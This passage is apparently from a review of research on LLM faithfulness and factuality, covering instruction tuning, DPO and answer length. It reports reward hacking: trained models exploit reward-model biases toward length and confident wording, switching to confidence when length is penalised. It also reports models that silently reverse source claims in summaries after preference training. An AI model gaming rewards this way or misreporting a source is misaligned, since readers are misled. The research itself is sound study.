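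2. Score each answer automatically for task performance, and for either instruction following or faithfulness, depending on the kind of prompt. The second score counts double.
3. Keep only the best answer to each prompt, with 2,000 prompts from each of the four training datasets.
4. Train the model on these 8,000 answers for a single pass at a low learning rate.

A variant, RESET-S, drew twice as many candidate answers, replaced GPT-4 with a weaker judge and kept only 2,000 examples in all.

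| Model | Faithfulness, abstractive | Faithfulness, extractive | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Trained on source-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Trained on the mixture | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The 0.85 for RESET is the paper's figure, although the three scores behind it average 0.88.

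Mixing the two kinds of training was enough to recover most of the performance that each had reduced. A model can evidently learn both to follow open-ended instructions and to stay close to a source, provided that its training continues to include both. The trade-off therefore seems to come more from training on one task at a time than from a conflict between the two skills.

RESET's further gains are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues selected the training answers with the same kinds of automatic scores that they later used for evaluation, so the model may partly have learned to do well on those scores. The gains did carry over to datasets absent from training, but nobody checked the answers by hand. Wu and colleagues also conclude from RESET-S that a smaller, better dataset beats a larger one, but they changed the number of samples and the judge as well as the size, so it is unclear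 which change helped.

### How reliance on the source rises and then falls

Keeping source-based examples in the instruction data doesn't always preserve faithfulness. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on three public instruction sets and tested them repeatedly during training. About 30% of the examples in one of the sets, Alpaca, come with a source.

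Their tests put the source in conflict with what the model had learned. One used passages about invented world events, another used biographies of 500 real people with some details swapped, and a third asked for a familiar saying with the wrong ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". An answer counted as following the source if it contained the source's version.

When the researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on the Tulu instruction set, the rate at which it followed the passages about invented events rose from around 40% to almost 90% early in training, then gradually declined. On the sayings, the rate rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Meanwhile, the model's average score on standard benchmarks kept improving. Those benchmarks included SQuAD, but its passages are generally true, so a model can often answer correctly from either memory or the passage.

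Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by removing examples from the training data:

- They removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or capitals and then tested the model on passages with false capitals. Reliance on the source still fell, so the model had not simply memorised the relevant facts during tuning.
- They kept only examples that came with a source. Reliance still fell, so a shortage of such examples was not the cause either.
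- They removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model found easiest to predict without the source. This time, reliance barely fell. The same filter also prevented the decline when the researchers tuned the model on SQuAD.

The examples responsible therefore seem to be those in which the model does not need the source to answer. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for and the source is an overview of his career, the model can answer from the source or from what it learned in training.

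The proposed mechanism depends on which examples contribute most to the loss that training reduces. For each correct token, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Early on, the loss is highest for examples that the model can't answer without the source, so they dominate the updates and train the model to use the source. Their loss then falls, and redundant examples, which the model can also answer from memory, matter more. Suppose that the source leads the model to give "Argentina" a probability of 0.6. If the model also draws on memory and reaches 0.9, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11. Repeated over many examples, such gains shift the model back towards its parametric knowledge.

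Goyal and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs in a single-layer model under simplifying assumptions. In Llama 7B, attention to the source also rose and then fell, though they don't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

In the example that opens the paper, Llama 2 7B's reliance on its source rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Even after the decline, the finished model followed the source slightly more often than the base model did. Every source in these tests was false or contrary to common knowledge, so a model that ignored it became less faithful but often more correct.

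### Marking the prompts that depend on a source

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, suspected that tuned models can still use a source but learn to give the user's text too little weight. They asked models about a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. Most of the eight tuned models did worse than their base versions when the prompt used a chat template. Removing the template reduced the errors considerably, so the models could still find the sentence.

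The score counted keywords in the first 100 tokens of the answer, so a wordy opening could have lowered the tuned models' scores. But Wang and colleagues also found that, with the template, the models gave less attention to the user's tokens, meaning that those tokens had less influence on the next word. When they shifted Llama-2-13B-Chat's attention back towards the user's text, the share of keywords it found rose from 0.921 to 0.938, compared with 0.958 without the template. The same intervention slightly lowered the model's score on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic.

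The researchers then tried to prevent the problem during tuning. For every response in an instruction set, they measured how strongly a small tuned model attended to the user's text while generating it. They used one middle layer and, for each token, the part of that layer that attended most to the user's text. If the average across tokens exceeded 0.6, they treated the response as dependent on the user's text and added an indicator token to the instruction. Only 10% of instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM passed this threshold. After tuning, a user can add the token to a question to make the model rely more on the source.

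The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, first with ordinary tuning and then with the indicator. SQuAD scores are the percentage of responses that contained the reference answer. MT-Bench is a general test in which GPT-4 rates a model's responses out of 10.

| Instruction set | Hidden-sentence recall | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 0.338 → 0.701 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 6.5 → 5.7 |
| UltraChat | 0.985 → 0.973 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
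| WizardLM | 0.738 → 0.925 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 5.8 → 6.2 |

Across three models and three instruction sets, the indicator raised SQuAD scores in all nine cases, by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. MT-Bench scores fell in three of the nine, including those for the two larger models tuned on ShareGPT, where the marked examples were rarest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the indicator may also carry over other features of the marked examples, such as their style, particularly when there are few of them.

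The indicator makes models better at finding an answer in the source, but none of these scores measures unsupported additions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the indicator also reduces them.

### When relying on the source makes answers worse

Both of these studies treat greater reliance on the source as an improvement. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested what a model loses when it relies more on the source. They tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, so only their relevance changed. None, four or eight of them were from the question's own subject.

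The researchers then tested each model on new questions with documents that supported the right answer, with documents that supported a wrong answer, and with no documents. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the documents were right but significantly worse when they were wrong or absent. The drop without documents persisted when the researchers changed the test prompts to match the format of the training with irrelevant documents, so an unfamiliar layout doesn't explain it.

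Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model needs to store less information in its weights when the prompt supplies it. Their measurements fit this account. When the prompt included relevant documents, training updates shifted away from the parts of the network that researchers often associate with stored facts and towards the attention layers, which draw information from the prompt.

This result need not contradict the finding of Goyal and colleagues that redundant sources teach a model to use its memory, because the two studies made different comparisons. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared relevant documents with irrelevant ones, and unsurprisingly a model learns to use documents that help. Goyal and colleagues followed a model through a single training run and found that some of its early reliance on the sources later faded.

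Both studies imply that relying more on the source makes answers more accurate only if the source is good, so a developer needs to know how good the sources will be to choose the right amount of reliance.

### Accurate training data that made a model less accurate

Unlike the experiments above, which concern a model's use of a source, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, studied how tuning affects factual correctness when there is no source. They first had Llama-2 7B write biographies, with 500 people as subjects for training and 183 others for testing, and scored factual precision with FActScore.

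To get better training material, the researchers gave the base model retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then tuned one copy of the model on these biographies and another on biographies that the base model had written without them. Neither copy had access to retrieved documents during the test.

They also tried DPO with two kinds of preference pair. In one, the preferred biography was generated with retrieval and the rejected one without it. In the other, the base model alone generated both, and they used FActScore to choose the preferred one.

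| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Tuned on retrieval-aided biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-aided biographies preferred | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

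Training on the more accurate texts produced the less accurate model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in those texts that the model hadn't already learned. A biography written with retrieval contains details from documents, but the model is tuned only on the instruction and the finished text. Without the documents, it most easily learns the general pattern, for instance that a biography gives a birth date, a school and a prize. When it later writes about someone else, it fills in the pattern whether or not it has learned the facts.

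For ordinary tuning, the difference is only 2.2 points on 183 biographies, too small to prove much on its own. The DPO result is far stronger. Compared with the copy tuned on retrieval-aided biographies, the DPO model made 11.2 more false claims per biography and slightly fewer true ones. It made about 48 claims per biography, while the base model and its retrieval-aided version each made about 35. The preferred texts were therefore no more detailed than the rejected ones, at least by this count, so the model wasn't just imitating their length.

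This is clear evidence that training can cause a model to add false content. The models had no source that could have misled them, and FActScore compares claims with Wikipedia rather than with a short reference answer. Some true claims may count as false because Wikipedia omits them, but that would affect every version of the model.

### Longer answers after preference training

Biographies test factual knowledge and little else, so Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with general instructions and a much larger model, Llama-2 70B. They tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then applied standard DPO to pairs of the model's own answers, which the model itself had rated for how well they followed the instruction.

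With five examples in its prompt, the base model had a FActScore of 53.1 on biographies. After tuning on the human answers, it scored 44.7. Its biographies contained two-thirds more claims, and 70% of the additional claims were false.

Standard DPO made the answers longer again. The next table gives results for the same biographies. The win rate is the percentage of the 805 general instructions in AlpacaEval on which a GPT-4 model preferred a model's response to that of the model trained with standard DPO. The paper doesn't give a unit for length, though characters seem likely.

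| Llama-2 70B | FActScore | True claims | False claims | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 1,221 | 27.1 |
| The same, then standard DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 1,494 | 50.0 |
| The same, then DPO for factuality only | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 1,166 | 40.8 |
| The same, then DPO for both | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 1,395 | 51.7 |
| FLAME, with changes to both stages | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | not reported | 51.2 |

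With standard DPO, the biographies grew by 22% and the number of false claims by 31%, so false claims per unit of length rose by only about 7%. The added length accounts for most of the additional errors.

Longer answers were not necessarily worse on the other two test sets. On 241 AlpacaEval instructions that call for facts, standard DPO lengthened the answers by 64%, adding 6.2 true claims and 5.6 false ones per answer. On 141 knowledge questions from FAVA, it added 6.9 true claims and only 1.0 false one per answer. Results were worst on biographies, perhaps because some of the people are obscure and the model soon runs out of accurate information about them.

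Lin and colleagues' remedy changes both stages of training:

1. A tuned model first sorts the instructions into those that need a factual answer, such as a request for a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.
2. For factual instructions, the base model writes the training answers itself, after seeing five similar instructions with human answers. The remaining instructions keep their human answers. The model therefore gets less practice at stating facts it doesn't know.
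3. For DPO, the researchers keep the standard preference pairs and add pairs for factual instructions. They split several of the model's answers into claims, check the claims against retrieved text, and prefer the answer with the highest share of correct claims to the one with the lowest. They drop a pair if its answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

Compared with standard training, FLAME raised the FActScore on biographies from 42.3 to 47.9 and won slightly more than half of the AlpacaEval comparisons. Its biographies had more true claims and fewer false ones. In Lin and colleagues' examples, the version with both kinds of preference pair wrote a shorter biography of a little-known actress but a detailed one of a famous actor, which is better than making every answer short. Still, more than half of the claims in FLAME's biographies were false, and its FActScore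 was below the base model's 53.1.

When the researchers applied the factuality pairs to every instruction instead of sorting the instructions, the FActScore rose slightly from 45.0 to 46.8, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Later work on factuality rewards addresses the same trade-off.

### How preference training comes to reward length

Annotators who compare two responses often choose the longer one. A reward model, which produces the scores that guide reinforcement learning, is trained to predict these choices, so it tends to score longer responses higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of choices and can give it the same preference for length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early study of this correlation between length and reward.

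*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well length alone predicts people's choices, using about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users judge two models' answers to their own questions. Always picking the longer answer matched the users' choices 65.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two strong reward models. If guessing gives 50%, the length rule achieves more than half of the better reward model's improvement over guessing.

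Not all of this is bias, since a longer answer may be longer because it contains more of what the user wanted. But a preference for length that is harmless in a single comparison can grow during training. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution to that problem:

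- probability of an answer after training ∝ its probability before training × e^(reward ÷ β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, and the longer one earns 0.1 more reward only because of its length. With β at 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth's experiments, the longer answer would end up about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as the shorter one. Real training stops well before this limit, but the formula shows why a small bias in the reward can change a model's style so much.

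The same preference affects evaluations judged by a language model. In the FLAME experiment, the average length of the AlpacaEval answers was 897 after tuning on human answers, 1,160 after DPO for factuality only, 1,470 after standard DPO and 1,474 after DPO for both. The win rates rise in the same order. Better content could also explain this, and the win rates alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

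Length-controlled evaluation attempts to remove the reward for padding when a judge compares answers from two systems. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, and then estimates how often each system would have won if both answers had been equally long. The method doesn't check facts, so a system that adds false details can still win if the judge believes them.

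### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now curate their preference data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this curation has worked. They examined four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Each problem in a set of school mathematics problems had a correct solution (about 171 words), an incorrect one (about 184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words on average).

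A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded. The older model did no better than chance with solutions of normal length, but usually chose the correct one when it was the longest. Several newer models had the opposite bias and penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one.

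Newer reward models can still give longer answers higher scores. On RewardBench 2, a varied set of prompts and responses, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest open reward models. Longer responses in that set may simply be better on average. The mathematics test comes closer to isolating the effect of length because it holds correctness fixed, but a small language model wrote the padded solutions and may have introduced flaws that deserved a lower score.

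Fein and colleagues also weakened the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal states on padded solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. In the older model, the correlation on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When all five models ranked 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what happens in training, the average strength of the correlation was only 0.10 before the change and 0.04 after it. The direct pull towards longer answers therefore seems fairly weak in current reward models.

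Another bias, toward confident wording, may matter more for false content. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6%. Training on such rewards could teach a model to state details confidently even when it has no basis for them.

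Correcting length alone can make that worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against the Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change the model's confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

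Lamparth and colleagues argue that features such as length and confidence tend to occur together in the responses that reward models prefer, so when training blocks one way of getting a higher reward, the model uses another. Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't reveal this, because the trained model will write responses unlike those in the set. The researchers reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule this out. Their own experiment used one small model and one reward model, so how often it happens is still unknown.

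### Changed claims instead of added ones

Preference training can also reduce faithfulness in a way unrelated to verbosity. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of nearly identical documents. One document in each pair made a claim that models generally accept, and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary was faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate note of disagreement. The researchers subtracted the percentage of faithful summaries for the documents with conflicting claims from the percentage for those with accepted claims.

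For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model with published intermediate stages, this gap rose from 6.3 percentage points after instruction tuning to 26.1 after DPO. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it rose from 4.2 to 31.2. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the larger model silently reported the opposite of the source in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after it.

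Safety training explains only part of the gap. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the training without safety data, faithfulness on the sensitive documents improved by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap narrowed only from 21.8 to 20.2. They also caution that the preference data, rather than DPO itself, may cause the effect.

These models replace a claim in the source with its reverse, so a summary can be unfaithful without being longer. If the source's claim is false, the reversed claim may well be true, making the summary less faithful but more factually correct. The summary would still misinform a reader who wanted to know what the document said.

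## Experiments that vary the length of the answer

Preference training tends to make answers longer, and some of the resulting models also state more false claims. Because training also changes the model in other ways, researchers can study length more directly by asking a single model for shorter and longer answers to the same questions.

### How extra claims affect precision

Suppose a model can make six claims in answer to a question and states the surest ones first. The second column gives a hypothetical chance that each claim is true, independent of the others.

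| Claims in the answer | Chance that the newest claim is true | Expected true claims | Expected precision | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.83 | 0.94 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.63 | 0.91 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 4.28 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 4.78 | 0.80 | 22% |

Precision falls because each new claim is less likely to be true than the ones before it. If every claim had a 0.90 chance of being true, expected precision would be 0.90 at any length, although the chance of an answer with no errors would fall from 81% with two claims to 53% with six. The same reasoning applies to faithfulness if the probabilities are the chances that the source supports each claim.

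A longer answer can still be better, since an answer with six claims gives the reader almost three more true claims than an answer with two. Whether it is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. If a false claim does twice as much harm as a true claim does good, a claim is worth adding only when its chance of being true is above 2/3, so this model should stop after four claims. The calculation also holds only if longer answers contain more facts, and Santillana's prompt asking for every fact often failed to produce more.

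### Longer and shorter answers from GPT-4o

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, some of them obscure, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from about 100 to about 500 words. The model wrote from parametric knowledge alone.

The researchers built their own claim-based scorer, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), which works as follows:

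1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. It compares each claim with a retrieved Wikipedia page.
3. If the page doesn't support a claim, the model rewrites the claim to stand alone, runs one Google search and checks the results. A claim that fails this check too counts as false.

The web search confirms some true claims that FActScore would reject. For example, the Wikipedia page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't support the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's own page does. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies. BAFE's labels matched the majority label on 89.3% of them, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for FActScore. BAFE cost about 7 cents per answer, while SAFE cost 49 cents.

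Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The drop in the biographies' accuracy understates how often the additional claims are false, because the average for a long answer also includes the more reliable claims that a short answer would contain. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, the 500-word biographies had 4.8 times as many true claims as the 100-word ones and 8.6 times as many false ones. About 10.5% of the additional claims would then be false, compared with 5.5% of the claims in the short biographies.

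Some of the four-point decline could come from scoring errors. BAFE disagreed with the annotators on almost 11% of claims, which is more than the decline itself. Errors that are equally common at every length wouldn't create a decline, but longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, and a single web search is more likely to miss the evidence for those.

### Three possible causes of the decline

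Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three explanations: early errors might cause later ones, a long text might make it harder for the model to stay accurate, or the model might run out of facts it knows well.

They first tested whether errors propagate by marking each claim in a biography as true or false and correlating each label with those of later claims. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. Even the 0.1 may not mean that one error caused the next, since neighbouring claims often concern the same event.

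They then deliberately introduced errors into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943. The errors lowered the first sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence's precision barely changed, from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across all the later sentences rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

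This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers controlled the error. However, a wrong birth date affects little else in a biography. A false statement about someone's profession might affect more, because the model would have to invent a career to match it.

To test whether earlier text affects the accuracy of what follows, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. When the first section, on early life, grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section was on personal life instead, precision rose from 92.5% to 92.8% as that section grew. A few hundred more words of preceding text therefore had little effect on accuracy.

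To test the last explanation, they kept the answers at about 400 words and varied the number of topics. One prompt asked for 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, and another asked for 200 words on each of two topics. They pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Covering two topics raised precision for every pair they tried, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and personal life, precision rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

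Since the answers were equally long, length alone can't explain this difference. The result fits the six-claim illustration, in which a model that must keep writing about one topic moves on to lower-confidence claims. Zhao and colleagues call this "facts exhaustion" and conclude that it is the main cause of the decline.

The researchers inferred from the pattern of errors that GPT-4o had run out of facts, but they did not measure its knowledge. The web may also have too few pages about an obscure person's childhood, which would make BAFE reject more true claims in the single-topic answers. One of their examples doesn't fit well with the idea that the model ran out of facts. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru says that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which the researchers mark as an error. The 100-word version dates his appointment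 to February 2010. Both versions cover the appointment, so this error did not come from a need for more facts.

### Asking for the same facts one at a time

In the Kakru example, the model may have known the right date but failed to produce it in the longer text. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested for this kind of failure. They wrote five factual questions on each of 600 topics and asked 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, each topic's questions both separately and combined into one. The models had no source to consult.

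All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. Both formats asked for the same facts, so running out of facts can't explain the difference. The combined answers weren't verbose either, since the prompt told the models to give only the requested information.

In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. The first questions were probably easier, so this drop may overstate the effect of position. Most models scored between 30% and 50% on the single questions overall, which makes 51.3% unusually high. The paper does not give accuracy by position for the single questions, which would show whether the first ones were easier.

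Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four right answers in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, and after three wrong ones, 24% of the time. ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors cascading, which seems to contradict Zhao's result. But the same pattern can appear when no answer affects another. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly on familiar topics and 20% on unfamiliar ones, then after four right answers the topic is almost certainly familiar, and the next answer has about a 60% chance of being right. After three wrong answers, the chance is 24%. These figures are close to the observed ones, so the runs provide little evidence of cascading errors.

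### Long answers from a source

Neither experiment gave the model a source, so the results don't directly apply to grounded answers. A model with a relevant source depends less on parametric knowledge, but it can still run out of material if the source has two useful sentences and the prompt asks for 500 words. The rest of the answer would then have to repeat the source, stretch its meaning or draw on parametric knowledge. A longer relevant source should let the model write more before this happens.

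Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied models that summarised documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split the summaries into claims, used a smaller model to estimate how strongly the document supported each claim, and averaged the scores within each fifth of a summary. These are the results for long summaries, which were up to 30% as long as the document.

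| Model and document length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 3,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also became less faithful towards the end of their answers, which matches where the unsupported spans appear in RAGTruth. Mistral often showed no such decline.

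A shortage of source material can't fully explain the drop in faithfulness. In summaries of only 100 to 200 words, faithfulness fell by a similar amount whether the document had 1,000 or 8,000 tokens, and an 8,000-token document contains far more facts than a 200-word summary can hold. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that a model becomes less faithful to the document when it attends more to its own text. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral gave all three similar amounts. This evidence is correlational, and the detailed comparison covers only two models.

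The scorer may also exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one piece of the document at a time and keeps the highest score, so a closing remark that accurately combines several passages could score badly. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so endings don't always score low. But journalists' summaries may not end with the general conclusions that chat models often add.

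### Faithfulness adjusted for length

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, varied answer length in a system that answers questions from retrieved passages. They used 50 questions from SQuAD v2, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and kept the passages, the model and its settings fixed. They compared three prompts: one for a single short sentence, a neutral one for an answer based on the context, and one for a detailed answer with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 scored faithfulness using Ragas.

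| Prompt | Average tokens | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Across all 150 answers, the correlation between length and faithfulness was −0.398. It was strongest for SQuAD v2, at −0.56, where detailed answers had an average faithfulness score of 0.539. SQuAD's reference answers are short phrases from a passage, so a detailed answer has to include much more than the reference does.

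Levy and colleagues adjusted the scores by fitting a line relating faithfulness to the logarithm of answer length, subtracting the line's prediction from each score, and adding back the overall average. After this adjustment, the detailed prompt scored higher. They conclude that short answers score higher without the adjustment only because they contain fewer claims to verify, and that detailed answers make more grounded claims "per unit of attempted content".

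That conclusion doesn't follow, because Ragas faithfulness measures the share of an answer's claims that are supported. It can fall only if the detailed answers contain a larger share of unsupported claims.

If the number of claims is proportional to the number of tokens, the detailed answers had about three times as many supported claims as the neutral ones and ten times as many unsupported ones. By this rough estimate, the source supported about 57% of the additional claims, compared with 86% of the claims in the neutral answers.

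Adjusting for length hides this difference. The prompt affects faithfulness partly by making the answer longer, so removing the effect of length removes much of what the experiment is meant to measure. In the six-claim illustration, a similar adjustment would give the two-claim and six-claim answers about the same score, even though their expected precision is 0.97 and 0.80. Someone deciding whether to ask for detail therefore needs the unadjusted scores. The adjustment is more useful for comparisons such as one between two retrievers whose answers happen to differ in length.

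The shortest answers weren't the most faithful, however. The neutral prompt scored 0.039 higher than the one-sentence prompt, although with 50 questions this could easily be chance. A longer style of answer did clearly better elsewhere in the paper, in a test with a collection of 100,000 documents. The prompt for one concise sentence scored 0.613, and the prompt for the longer style scored 0.774. The latter asked the model to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the context was insufficient, and those instructions, rather than the length, could explain the improvement.

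Levy and colleagues explain this result, too, by the number of claims, which they say inflates the faithfulness of verbose answers. The same mechanism can't both raise and lower the score. The effect depends on how well the source supports the added claims, and an instruction to cite passages probably improves that support.

### Length as a sign of uncertainty

Length and error can also be correlated because hard questions cause both. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call a response "verbosity compensation" when it could be shorter without losing information, even though the model was told to be concise. They compare this to people hesitating when unsure.

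They tested 14 models on five sets of questions, four of which came with source texts. Every reference answer had at most three words, and the prompt asked for a single phrase if possible. The researchers counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. They sorted the verbose responses that weren't fully correct into five types:

- vague answers, such as "It is very large" when the question asked for the size of a dataset
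- repetition of the question
- lists of several possible answers, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" for a question about costumes, where the right answer was bunny costumes
- unnecessary details
- unnecessary formatting

The paper reports average rates of verbose responses from 13.6% for Llama 3 70B to 74.2% for Mistral 7B. The Mistral figure appears to be a mistake, because the model's rates on the five datasets average 53.6%. The abstract's figure of 50.4% for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset, NarrativeQA. GPT-4o's average was 29.4%.

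Concise responses had an average of 12.1 points higher recall than verbose ones. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers. Extra words can lower F1 but not recall, so that scoring effect doesn't explain the gap. The gap reversed for some combinations of model and question set. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash had 9.4 points higher recall on NarrativeQA when its responses were verbose.

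Uncertainty also rose with length in all four models the researchers examined. They measured it by perplexity in the open models and by how much repeated answers to the same question differed in the closed one. They suggest that when no informative first word stands out, a model picks a safe one, perhaps from the question, and then has to write more to finish the sentence.

If this explanation is right, a longer answer is a symptom of the model not knowing, and shortening the answer wouldn't make it correct. For example, changing "It is very large" to "Large" doesn't make the answer more accurate. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations, found that wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer and that length alone often detected errors as well as more sophisticated methods. We would also expect this if length were a symptom.

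Zhao and Levy asked for answers of different lengths to the same questions, so their experiments can show whether length causes errors, which comparisons across different questions can't. When they asked for more text, the models added less reliable claims.

### When asking for a short answer does harm

The strongest evidence against simply asking for shorter answers comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI-testing company Giskard. It tested 17 models with and without an instruction to be concise. Eleven did significantly worse with the instruction, by up to 20%, and the other six showed no significant difference.

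The result concerns unusual questions, which the researchers wrote from satirical articles and ironic posts in English, French and Spanish. Many of them therefore have a false premise. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In response, a model invented a secret agreement with Italy and gave it a code name.

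Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if it accepted a false premise or repeated the satirical claim as fact. Any other answer passed, including wrong answers and statements that the model had no information. The score therefore measures resistance to misinformation but is a poor measure of factual precision. The tested models also had no source text, so the test didn't measure faithfulness.

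In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's post about the results, Dora (2025) suggests that a convincing rebuttal takes more words than a made-up answer. This is plausible, but a rebuttal such as "No such plan exists" is short enough for any of the prompts. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Three of the four English prompts for short answers told the model that it "must answer" the question, compared with one of the four ordinary prompts. A model told that it must answer may be less likely to reject the question, whatever the length limit.

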